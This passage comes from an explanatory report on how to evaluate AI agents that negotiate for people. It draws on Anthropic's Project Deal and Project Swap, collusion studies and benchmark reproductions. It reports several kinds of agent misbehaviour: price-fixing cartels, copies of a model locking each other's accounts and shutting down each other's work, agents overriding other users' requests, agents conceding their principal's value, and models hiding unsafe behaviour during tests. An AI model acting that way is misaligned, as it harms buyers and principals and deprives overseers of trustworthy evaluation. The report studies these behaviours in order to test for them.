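Each participant also ranked ten books, which let the researchers score the agents. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as its person's ranking. That is about 27 of the 45 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent choosing between two of the books would still pick the one its person liked less about two times in five.

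Some pairs of options matter more than others. Confusing the principal's ninth and tenth choices does no harm if the agent can get one of the first three, so a tester should also record how often the agent's favourite is among the principal's top few.

The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their participants, which better bargaining would not have fixed. The earlier experiment in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had a similar problem. The interviews took less than ten minutes, the agents couldn't consult anyone once trading began, and one agent bought its owner the exact snowboard the owner already had. A tester who looked only at the price might have counted that purchase as a success.

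An agent can also know what its principal wants and ignore it. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a simulated buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The buyer's agent agreed to pay $900, which was less than the usual $1,000 but $400 over budget.

To add this check to the rental, the tester can have a tenant rank ten outcomes, including "no deal", before the talks. The agent interviews the tenant and ranks the same outcomes. If the agent ranks "no deal" differently from the tenant, it doesn't know the tenant's reservation value and may capitulate without realising it. After the talks, the tenant places the final deal in their original ranking.

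### The gap between the two principals

Project Deal tested what happens when some people have better agents than others. Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then listed items, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system, without human intervention.

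The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, though the participants didn't know which one until the end. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then exchanged the goods.

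Because the same people offered the same items in every market, the researchers could estimate what a better agent was worth.

| Measure | Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.1 |
| Chance that an item sold | +6.6 percentage points* |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.2* |

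\* Could be due to chance.

The median item sold for $12 and the average item for about $20, so these differences aren't trivial. If the two price effects add together, an item would sell for about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. In an extreme case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. The price estimates may be somewhat too high, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

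The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral and each end meant that the deal was unfair to a different side. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. They had seen the outcomes of all four markets before ranking them, which is more than an ordinary customer would see.

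These findings mean that a tester can't rely on complaints to find out that one side has a worse agent. They don't prove that people can't tell, because with only 28 people, the true share who prefer the Opus results could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. An average fairness rating near 4 is also weak evidence that the individual deals were fair, since deals unfair in opposite directions would cancel out.

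Other simulations have found similar gaps. In the study that Stanford HAI describes, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality. Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the MIT competition with colleagues, thinks strong models could give skilled representation to people who could never afford it, but could widen the gap in bargaining power if they go mainly to those with the most resources (Colliander, 2026, *AI ska förhandla din lön*, on the Swedish business site Realtid).

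To measure the gap, the tester should keep the principal, the goal and the counterpart the same and change only the agent's model. In the rental, a weaker model might leave the tenant with the lopsided trade instead of the even one, a loss of 20 points that joint efficiency doesn't show.

### Tough instructions in the two projects

Some participants in Project Deal asked for friendly agents, while others asked for agents that would bargain hard. The aggressive instructions had no clear effect. Sellers with aggressive agents got roughly $6 more for the items they sold, but they had asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After the researchers accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and could be due to chance. These sellers were not clearly more likely to sell an item, and buyers with aggressive agents did not pay less.

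Colliander reports that 201 employees took part in Project Swap. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by about 0.12, six times as much. The model mattered more than the instructions, a pattern Anthropic reported from its many reruns of the market.

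These results are compatible, because Project Deal was too small to detect a modest effect. It estimated that aggressive instructions changed the chance of a sale by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The margin for the price that aggressive buyers paid was about $4. Participants also chose their own instructions, so those who wanted to bargain hard may have differed in other ways, as their higher asking prices suggest. Project Swap assigned the instructions and had many more runs.

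Project Swap's comparison also differed in that its considerate agents had instructions to look after other people, and some gave up a better book to do so. Part of the 0.02 may therefore come from what those agents gave away rather than from the ruthless agents' tough bargaining. A tester could separate the two effects by adding agents that have no instructions about how to treat others.

Neither project shows that ruthlessness is a good general strategy. In the MIT competition, warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In the other project, the counterparts were colleagues, and a colleague with a book to give away is easier to bargain with than a stranger who may walk out.

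### Cooperation or disloyalty

Some of the more cooperative agents in Project Swap knowingly accepted books lower on their principal's list so that every agent could get one, according to *未来买东西不用自己砍价?* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Whether this was good behaviour depends on what an agent owes its principal.

The agent was arguably disloyal. People who send an agent to a market expect it to act for them, and this one gave away something that belonged to its principal. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with human intermediaries such as American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients. A broker who accepted a worse price to help a stranger would violate that duty. The client might never find out, just as someone who goes home with a decent book doesn't know that a better one was available.

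The counterargument is that a principal's interests include more than the book. The participants were colleagues at an event meant to give everyone something to read, and many would probably have been unhappy to see somebody leave with nothing. One person in Project Deal told Claude that "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". An agent that haggled with a colleague for a few more dollars would have served that person badly.

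Under both arguments, the answer depends on what the principal would have agreed to. In Project Swap, the instruction to look after everyone came from the researchers, so an agent that followed it was obedient but not necessarily loyal to its participant. To check for loyalty, a tester can ask each participant before trading how far down their list they would go so that someone else doesn't leave empty-handed. If a participant would go as far as their third choice, an agent that accepts the fourth for them has given away too much.

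The sacrifice also has to help someone. Suppose an agent takes a book that its person values at 0.7 instead of one worth 0.9, and as a result another person gets a book worth 0.6 instead of nothing. The agent's person loses 0.2 and the other person gains 0.6, so the group gains 0.4 in total. If the other person would have found an equally good book anyway, the agent's person loses 0.2 and no one benefits.

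An agent may also be generous to its counterpart for reasons that have nothing to do with the principal. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether five models acted as if they cared about the welfare of other models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more for their own model family than for others. The models weren't negotiating for people, so the study doesn't show that either would give away a client's money. A tester can check for this by using a script to keep the counterpart's offers the same across games, and telling the agent in half of them that the counterpart is from its own model family and in the other half that it is from a different one.

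Too much loyalty to an instruction is also dangerous. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. They quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to lock each other's accounts and shut down their work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents explained their conflicting instructions, removed their malicious code and asked a person to intervene.

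One way to avoid such conflicts is to have a single agent serve everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) compared this with giving each user a separate agent in four simulated environments, including a group food order and a shared budget. The group did worse with separate agents in all four. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when the agents shared a budget, while food ordering improved more when the program made agents read their messages before ordering.

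A tester can make the same comparison in the rental example by giving one agent both point tables and asking it for a fair deal. If it finds the even trade and two separate agents don't, the difference in points is what the two sides lose by being represented separately. A landlord and a tenant may have good reasons not to tell a shared agent everything, so this test shows what is possible with full information rather than what they should accept.

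### When agents ought to compete

Sharing information, returning favours and keeping promises help a landlord and a tenant reach a good deal, but the same behaviour between two landlords can be collusion. Suppose two companies each have plenty of identical empty flats that cost $800 a month to provide, and tenants will pay up to $1,200. If the companies compete, each has a reason to undercut the other until the rent is close to $800. If their agents agree on $1,200, the companies gain $400 a month per flat, and the tenants lose the same amount. A test that scored only the two companies would record perfect cooperation and leave out the tenants' loss.

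To include the tenants, a tester can measure how far the price has risen from the competitive level towards the level that a single seller would choose:

(actual price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

A rent of $1,100 gives a score of 300/400, or 0.75. Here, a score of 0 is best for the public, and 1 is best for the two companies.

Economists had already found that simple programs trained to set prices could end up charging more than the competitive level, but it was unclear how much this mattered in practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran pricing experiments with agents based on language models, which need no such training. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small, apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions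 substantially affected how high prices went. The agents' written reasoning suggested that prices were high partly because the agents were trying to avoid price wars.

Tech Policy Press's *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* argues that neutral instructions about efficiency may be riskier than competitive ones, because they make it easier for agents to understand each other's intentions. A company could therefore cause collusion without meaning to, so a tester should try several ordinary wordings of the goal.

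Newer models collude readily when they can talk. In an experiment from Anthropic, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds with an optional chat. Every model tested used the chat to form cartels and set price floors. One seller proposed that the sellers all ask for 63 in the next round and not undercut each other.

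Removing the chat may not stop agents from coordinating prices. Anthropic's agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Equal prices alone are not proof of collusion, because competing sellers with the same costs should also end up charging the same. Collusion has to be judged by how far prices stay above the wholesale price of 10 and by what happens when one seller undercuts the others.

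The formula for repeated dilemmas shows when such restraint would pay. Suppose n identical sellers share a total profit of Π equally at the high price. A seller who undercuts takes nearly all of Π once, after which competition reduces everyone's profit to zero. Keeping the price high is then worthwhile if

δ ≥ (Π − Π/n) / (Π − 0) = 1 − 1/n,

where δ is again the chance of another round. The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.88 for eight. Collusion should therefore become harder as the number of sellers grows. If eight agents keep prices high when δ is only 0.5, they aren't responding to the incentives in the way that theory predicts, and adding more sellers may not protect buyers.

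To look for tacit collusion, a tester can have a scripted seller cut its price for one round. If the others respond with sharp cuts and later return to the high price, they are probably punishing the cut. *Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Linklaters, describes 2025 research in which AI agents learned this pattern without communicating. It also notes that parallel pricing without an agreement is not itself unlawful but is hard to distinguish from illegal signalling. Buyers lose either way, so a tester should measure their losses from the prices and check the messages separately for an agreement.

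Third parties can also lose in an ordinary negotiation. If the landlord and the tenant agree to have the repairs done cheaply at night, both may gain while the neighbours lose sleep. The simplest way to record this is to add a column of points for the neighbours, which neither agent tries to maximise, and report the neighbours' score beside those of the two principals.

### Norms for agents that negotiate

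In October 2026, the Financial Times cited unnamed people familiar with the work in reporting that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people. Anthropic declined to comment. The accounts by Colliander and 凤凰网 rely on that report, so they don't confirm it independently. According to these accounts, the company wants to understand how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome, and is working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other.

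How often an agent should check with its user is an open question. The results of Project Swap suggest that this could matter more than bargaining skill, since the agents mainly lacked information about what people wanted. A tester can let the tenant's agent ask the tenant no questions during the talks, then one, then three, and see how far the final deal moves up the tenant's own ranking. Asking too often makes the agent less useful, because a person who has to approve every step might as well negotiate directly.

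Another question is how wary an agent should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. Some agents try to manipulate their counterpart's instructions, so complete trust is unsafe. In the multi-agent experiments that Anthropic published in August, a model chose between options, such as routes, based on reports from four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

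But a different task required agents to trust an unusual report. Groups of four chose between two options. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong one, and the decisive evidence was spread among individual members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Telling agents to be more suspicious would probably help in the first task and hurt in the second. A test of wariness therefore needs both dishonest counterparts and honest ones with surprising information.

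Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. The user could state in advance how generous the agent may be, which would settle some of the dispute over the worse book. A tester could also check the transcript against these written limits. The Project Swap researchers suggest that agents may need certification, as brokers do, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The comparison of rankings is one such test, though nobody has established a passing score.

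A signed mandate protects only the people who sign it. For example, a tenant whose rent rises because several landlords' agents followed each other's prices may have no contract with most of those landlords, and there may be no message between the agents to use as evidence. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents jointly produced can reach anyone with the authority to correct it. When Anthropic published Project Deal in April, it wrote that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people did not yet exist.

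## Checking what the score tests

Suppose a landlord agent and a tenant agent reach the 70/70 trade in nearly every rental game. They may have learned each other's priorities by talking, or the model may have been trained on many negotiation exercises and be applying their usual answer, which is to trade a minor issue for a major one. Low scores are just as ambiguous, because an agent that understands its counterpart perfectly can still add up its points wrongly or accept a deal in a form the program can't read.

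### Other explanations for a score

A tester can check each explanation by changing one thing and keeping the rest of the game the same.

| What the score may reflect | Control in the rental |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Have the agent total its points for ten deals, then replay the games with a calculator |
| Output format | Let the agent correct an unreadable offer, and count unreadable endings separately from failed talks |
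| Holding to the assigned goal | Ask the agent to rank several deals halfway through, and compare the ranking with its table |
| Memory of a familiar case | Keep the story and change the points so that the usual answer is wrong |
| A habit of agreeing | Have a script make fixed offers above and below the reservation value |
| Awareness of being tested | Present the same negotiation as an ordinary task and as an announced test |

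Formatting errors can lower the scores of strong models too. In *PieArena*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its final result in the correct format only 68% of the time. It often failed because it added an explanation to an otherwise correct answer. Small models have more trouble. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) couldn't extract a deal from six of ten games played by a very small Qwen model. Models that formatted their answers wrongly also revealed their private plans to the other parties, which changed the negotiation.

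In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) checked whether agents held to their goals. In their contest, 25 teams wrote programs to guide the same small model, Gemma 2. A language model then summarised each program's intended strategy and compared it with what the agent did. Some agents got distracted from the task or acted more selfishly than intended, often because of the underlying model's limitations.

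Memory and a habit of agreeing can both show up in the ultimatum game. One player offers the other a share of 100 points, and both get nothing if the other refuses. People often refuse offers below about a third of the points. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed the game so that a player who refused got 40 points, then gave 12 small open models a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50. An agent that responds to the payoffs should now refuse anything below 40. Only one model did so reliably, the only one trained for reasoning. Another refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which suggests that it remembered the human threshold. A third model accepted every offer, even 10 points.

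Changing the payoffs is a better way to detect this than asking models whether they recognise the game, because recognition didn't predict their behaviour. When Bin Tareaf made cooperation the best choice in every round of a repeated dilemma, one model still defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it were playing the usual version.

A tester can also keep the payoffs and change the story, but wording affects behaviour for reasons other than memorisation. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with describing it as business, though this figure is rough because it relies on reconstructed results from earlier studies. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, swapping the order of the two options lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. The tester should therefore try several stories and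 orders before concluding that a model has memorised one of them.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is harder to control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Its accuracy score was above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier may partly have detected differences in the prompts' style, and the result doesn't show that the models behaved differently. However, *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to hide unsafe behaviour during tests. It also describes *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which showed that researchers can both detect and alter this awareness. A tester with access to a model's internals could therefore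 reduce the awareness and see whether cooperation falls.

An agent that sees a table of points may infer that it is playing a game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic stories about conflicts, and choices that were best for the group became 10.6 percentage points less common across 14 models. The models may have recognised a game theory exercise, or the numbers may just have made the incentives clearer. Either way, a test with visible points may underestimate how cooperative the same agents would be in ordinary work.

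### Reproducing the six-party benchmark

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated the six-party negotiation of Abdelnabi and colleagues with other models. The first, García and colleagues, tested whether the conversation was necessary. They gave the party that makes the final proposal the opening deal and the general description of the game, and had it work out the proposal alone.

One agent working alone did as well as six agents talking. GPT-4o mini proposed an acceptable final deal in 80% of games when six agents talked, 80% when one agent prompted itself six times, and 90% when one agent tried only once. The samples were too small to show which setup was best, but the results gave no evidence that talking helped.

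One reason is that the description reveals many of the parties' preferences, such as the Environmental League's fear of harm to dolphins and sea lions. The other five parties also have no real vote, because the program accepts a deal for them whenever it meets their minimum score. They can affect the result only by persuading the proposer. García and colleagues conclude that the benchmark doesn't measure communication or negotiation. More precisely, an agent can pass without doing either, so passing isn't evidence of them.

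The rental has a similar weakness. Without learning anything about the tenant, a landlord can demand its best option on everything except repairs, the issue it cares least about. If the tenant accepts, the landlord scores 90 and the tenant 50, with a joint efficiency of 100%. A tester should therefore run the rental with one agent proposing alone, and credit the conversation only with improvement over that result. Raising both reservation values to 60 makes the shortcut less reliable, because only two deals then help both sides, and a landlord proposing alone would have to guess whether to concede on the rent or the lease.

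Some of the 77 acceptable deals that García and colleagues counted were much better than others for the group as a whole, with average scores ranging from 51.5 to 69.8. García and colleagues also argue that agents have little left to improve once they find an acceptable deal, because 62 of the 77 are on the Pareto frontier. But with six parties, nearly any change to a deal hurts someone, so a deal can be on the frontier without being among the best for the group.

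The second study, *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the benchmark ranks models consistently. The table shows how often each model's final proposal was acceptable. The last column shows the results for a simple rule in which each party in turn changes the current deal until it meets that party's own minimum.

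| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 80% | 85% | 63% |
| Same points, new story | 55% | 60% | 95% | |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% | 79% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% | 68% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% | 83% |

With 20 games per cell, chance could explain the changes in the second row but not the difference between GPT-4o mini and Mistral-Small in Game 3. However, Mistral-Small appeared to be the better negotiator in the original game. The simple rule, which involves no conversation, beat GPT-4o mini in every game where the researchers tested both.

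The prompt also affected the comparison. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried 16 combinations of reasoning steps. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65% and was highest with none of the optional steps, while Qwen's stayed between 80% and 95%. García and colleagues had found that reasoning steps helped GPT-4o mini, so their claim that the steps help holds only for some models and combinations.

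Both research groups confirmed that larger open models do better than small ones, which often fail on formatting. Agents also followed instructions to be greedy, but the effect on the group varied. When every party was greedy, Qwen's success rate fell from 85% to 15%, while GPT-4o mini's barely changed. When one party tried to sabotage the talks, GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 55% to 90%.

The second group also fixed errors in the scoring program, which sometimes counted an earlier proposal when it could not read the final one. The two groups report different numbers of acceptable deals in the original game (77 and 55), so anyone using the benchmark should recalculate that number first.

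### Comparing agents with people

Similar totals can come from very different behaviour. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player had coloured chips and privately knew what each colour was worth to them. If one player valued a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, both could gain from a trade. The researchers then ran the same games with groups of language-model agents and groups of programs that calculated which trades to propose.

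In the version with three colours, GPT-4o agents captured 62% of the highest possible total gain and people captured 59%. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered many chips in return for a few, sometimes at a loss to themselves, and other copies of the same model readily accepted these offers. The calculating programs asked for more than they gave and had many offers refused, but they captured more of the possible gain than either group.

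In a group of copies, what one agent gives away another receives, so the total may not reveal excessive concessions. Qian and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that agents may concede too much because of training on cooperative dialogue, caution when they get no feedback, or a learned dislike of unequal outcomes. They also didn't pair agents with people or let anyone chat, so the study doesn't show how much a person could exploit the agents. Both models date from 2024, and two newer ones were left out because they couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

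*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared what people and models said in an argument. It used 248 conversations in which two people played a buyer and a seller disputing an online order, and 250 generated with each of four models. The agents received personalities and priorities that matched the human distribution.

Which model came closest to people depended on the measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was closest in how often it appealed to interests, rights or power, but furthest in how much anger it expressed. GPT-4.1 was closest in anger and in how far the two speakers adapted their language to each other. According to an automatic classifier, all four models expressed more anger than people, from about 1.6 times as much for GPT-4.1 to 2.3 times for Claude. The models also varied less than people from one conversation to the next. Claude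 almost never walked away, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 53% of its conversations.

These differences matter when agents stand in for people. If a company tests a complaints procedure on agents that never walk away, it won't learn which customers it would lose. If the agents vary less than people do, the company will also underestimate how often extreme cases occur.

Models standing in for people can also respond differently from people to a change in the rules. In a game where players contribute to a shared fund, Bin Tareaf found that eight of 11 models matched people's average contribution in the first round, but none did in the last. Letting players pay to punish others raises contributions in human experiments, but it lowered them in four of nine cases among the models. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people's cooperation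 changed when they kept getting new partners, while three open models stayed highly cooperative and two others cooperated more.

Agents are therefore useful for finding mistakes in an experiment's rules, or for suggesting how people might behave at the start. They are a poor basis for predicting how people will respond to a new rule unless someone has checked similar predictions against human data.

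To claim that agents match people, a tester should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then show that the full range within the margin of error stays under that limit. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points and agents cooperate 5 points less than people. With a margin of error of 4 points, the difference is between 1 and 9 points, so the two match by this standard. With a margin of 12 points, the difference could be as large as 17, so the test wouldn't show that agents and people behave alike, even though the difference wouldn't be statistically significant.

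### A general skill or one game

The best strategy in one negotiation can be among the worst in another. Benac and colleagues built a benchmark that includes five games based on position papers from a climate negotiation exercise in which participants played countries. They tested planning programs on these games and on randomly generated ones. The programs did not converse, and they differed only in how they valued a partly completed agreement. The table shows how much each program raised the parties' combined payoff compared with no negotiation. The first three columns are for games in which the parties' interests were often opposed.

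| Strategy | Mixed gains and losses | Mostly losses, with traps | Mostly gains | Climate exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the immediate payoff | +14.5 | −12.8 | +46.9 | +18.9 |
| Avoid commitments that risk a loss | −14.5 | +11.6 | −260.5 | −82.7 |
| Secure gains early in case others carry out threats | −34.1 | −196.6 | +53.7 | +26.6 |

The traps are deals that look good at first but lead to large losses later. A different strategy ranks first in each of the first three columns. In the climate games, the first and third strategies are too close to tell apart.

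Benac and colleagues kept the protocol the same throughout, so these results show only that the payoffs matter. The protocol can matter too. In Davidson and colleagues' rental games, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 depended on whether the agents could see the round number.

The strongest evidence of a general skill comes from tests with new situations and partners. In Smith and colleagues' contest, teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the researchers evaluated them on 14 hidden ones. Some agents had to join a group with its own customs, while others formed the majority and had to deal with a few outsiders. The same three agents ranked highest under several ranking methods, and the best agents differed most from a simple baseline in their ability to persuade.

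But all those rankings used the same set of games, and scores varied greatly between scenarios. Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, which suggests they had tuned their agents to particular situations. Only five of the 25 agents clearly beat the baseline.

Consistent behaviour doesn't prove skill either. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tested models on two versions of a game in which players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Behaviour depended more on the model than on the version of the game or the prompt. A model that always passes would be consistent but easy to exploit.

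To separate a general skill from performance in one game, a tester can start by measuring how well models' scores in one game predict their scores in another. Random variation makes this correlation look weaker than it is, but the tester can correct for it:

corrected correlation = correlation between games / √(reliability of game 1 × reliability of game 2).

Reliability is the correlation between scores from two runs of the same game. If two games correlate at 0.4 and each has a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

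The shared part may still be general ability rather than social skill. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) found that models with higher scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics generally negotiated better prices. If r is the corrected correlation between the two games, and g₁ and g₂ are each game's correlation with general ability, the correlation that remains is

(r − g₁g₂) / √((1 − g₁²)(1 − g₂²)).

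With r = 0.5 and g₁ = g₂ = 0.7, this is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. General ability would then explain almost everything the two games have in common.

It would therefore be good evidence for a general social skill if scores still correlated after this correction, across many models and games that need different behaviour, including some where the right choice is to refuse. If the models' ranking stayed the same when the tester repeated one game, but changed in other games by more than chance can explain, that would be evidence that the test measures only that game. Existing studies come closer to showing the second pattern, but most have too few models or too few games to settle the question.

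### A checklist for published results

- Did the agents do better with conversation than one agent proposing alone, or a simple rule?
- Did the researchers count arithmetic and formatting errors separately from bad bargaining?
- Did the agents refuse when no acceptable deal existed?
- Did the result hold up with a new story, a different order of options and changed payoffs?
- Did the models keep their ranking with other games, prompts and partners, and were the gaps larger than the margin of error?
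- If the study compares agents with people, did it compare their moves, their variety and their response to new rules as well as their average score?
- Which versions of the models did the researchers test, and are they still in use?
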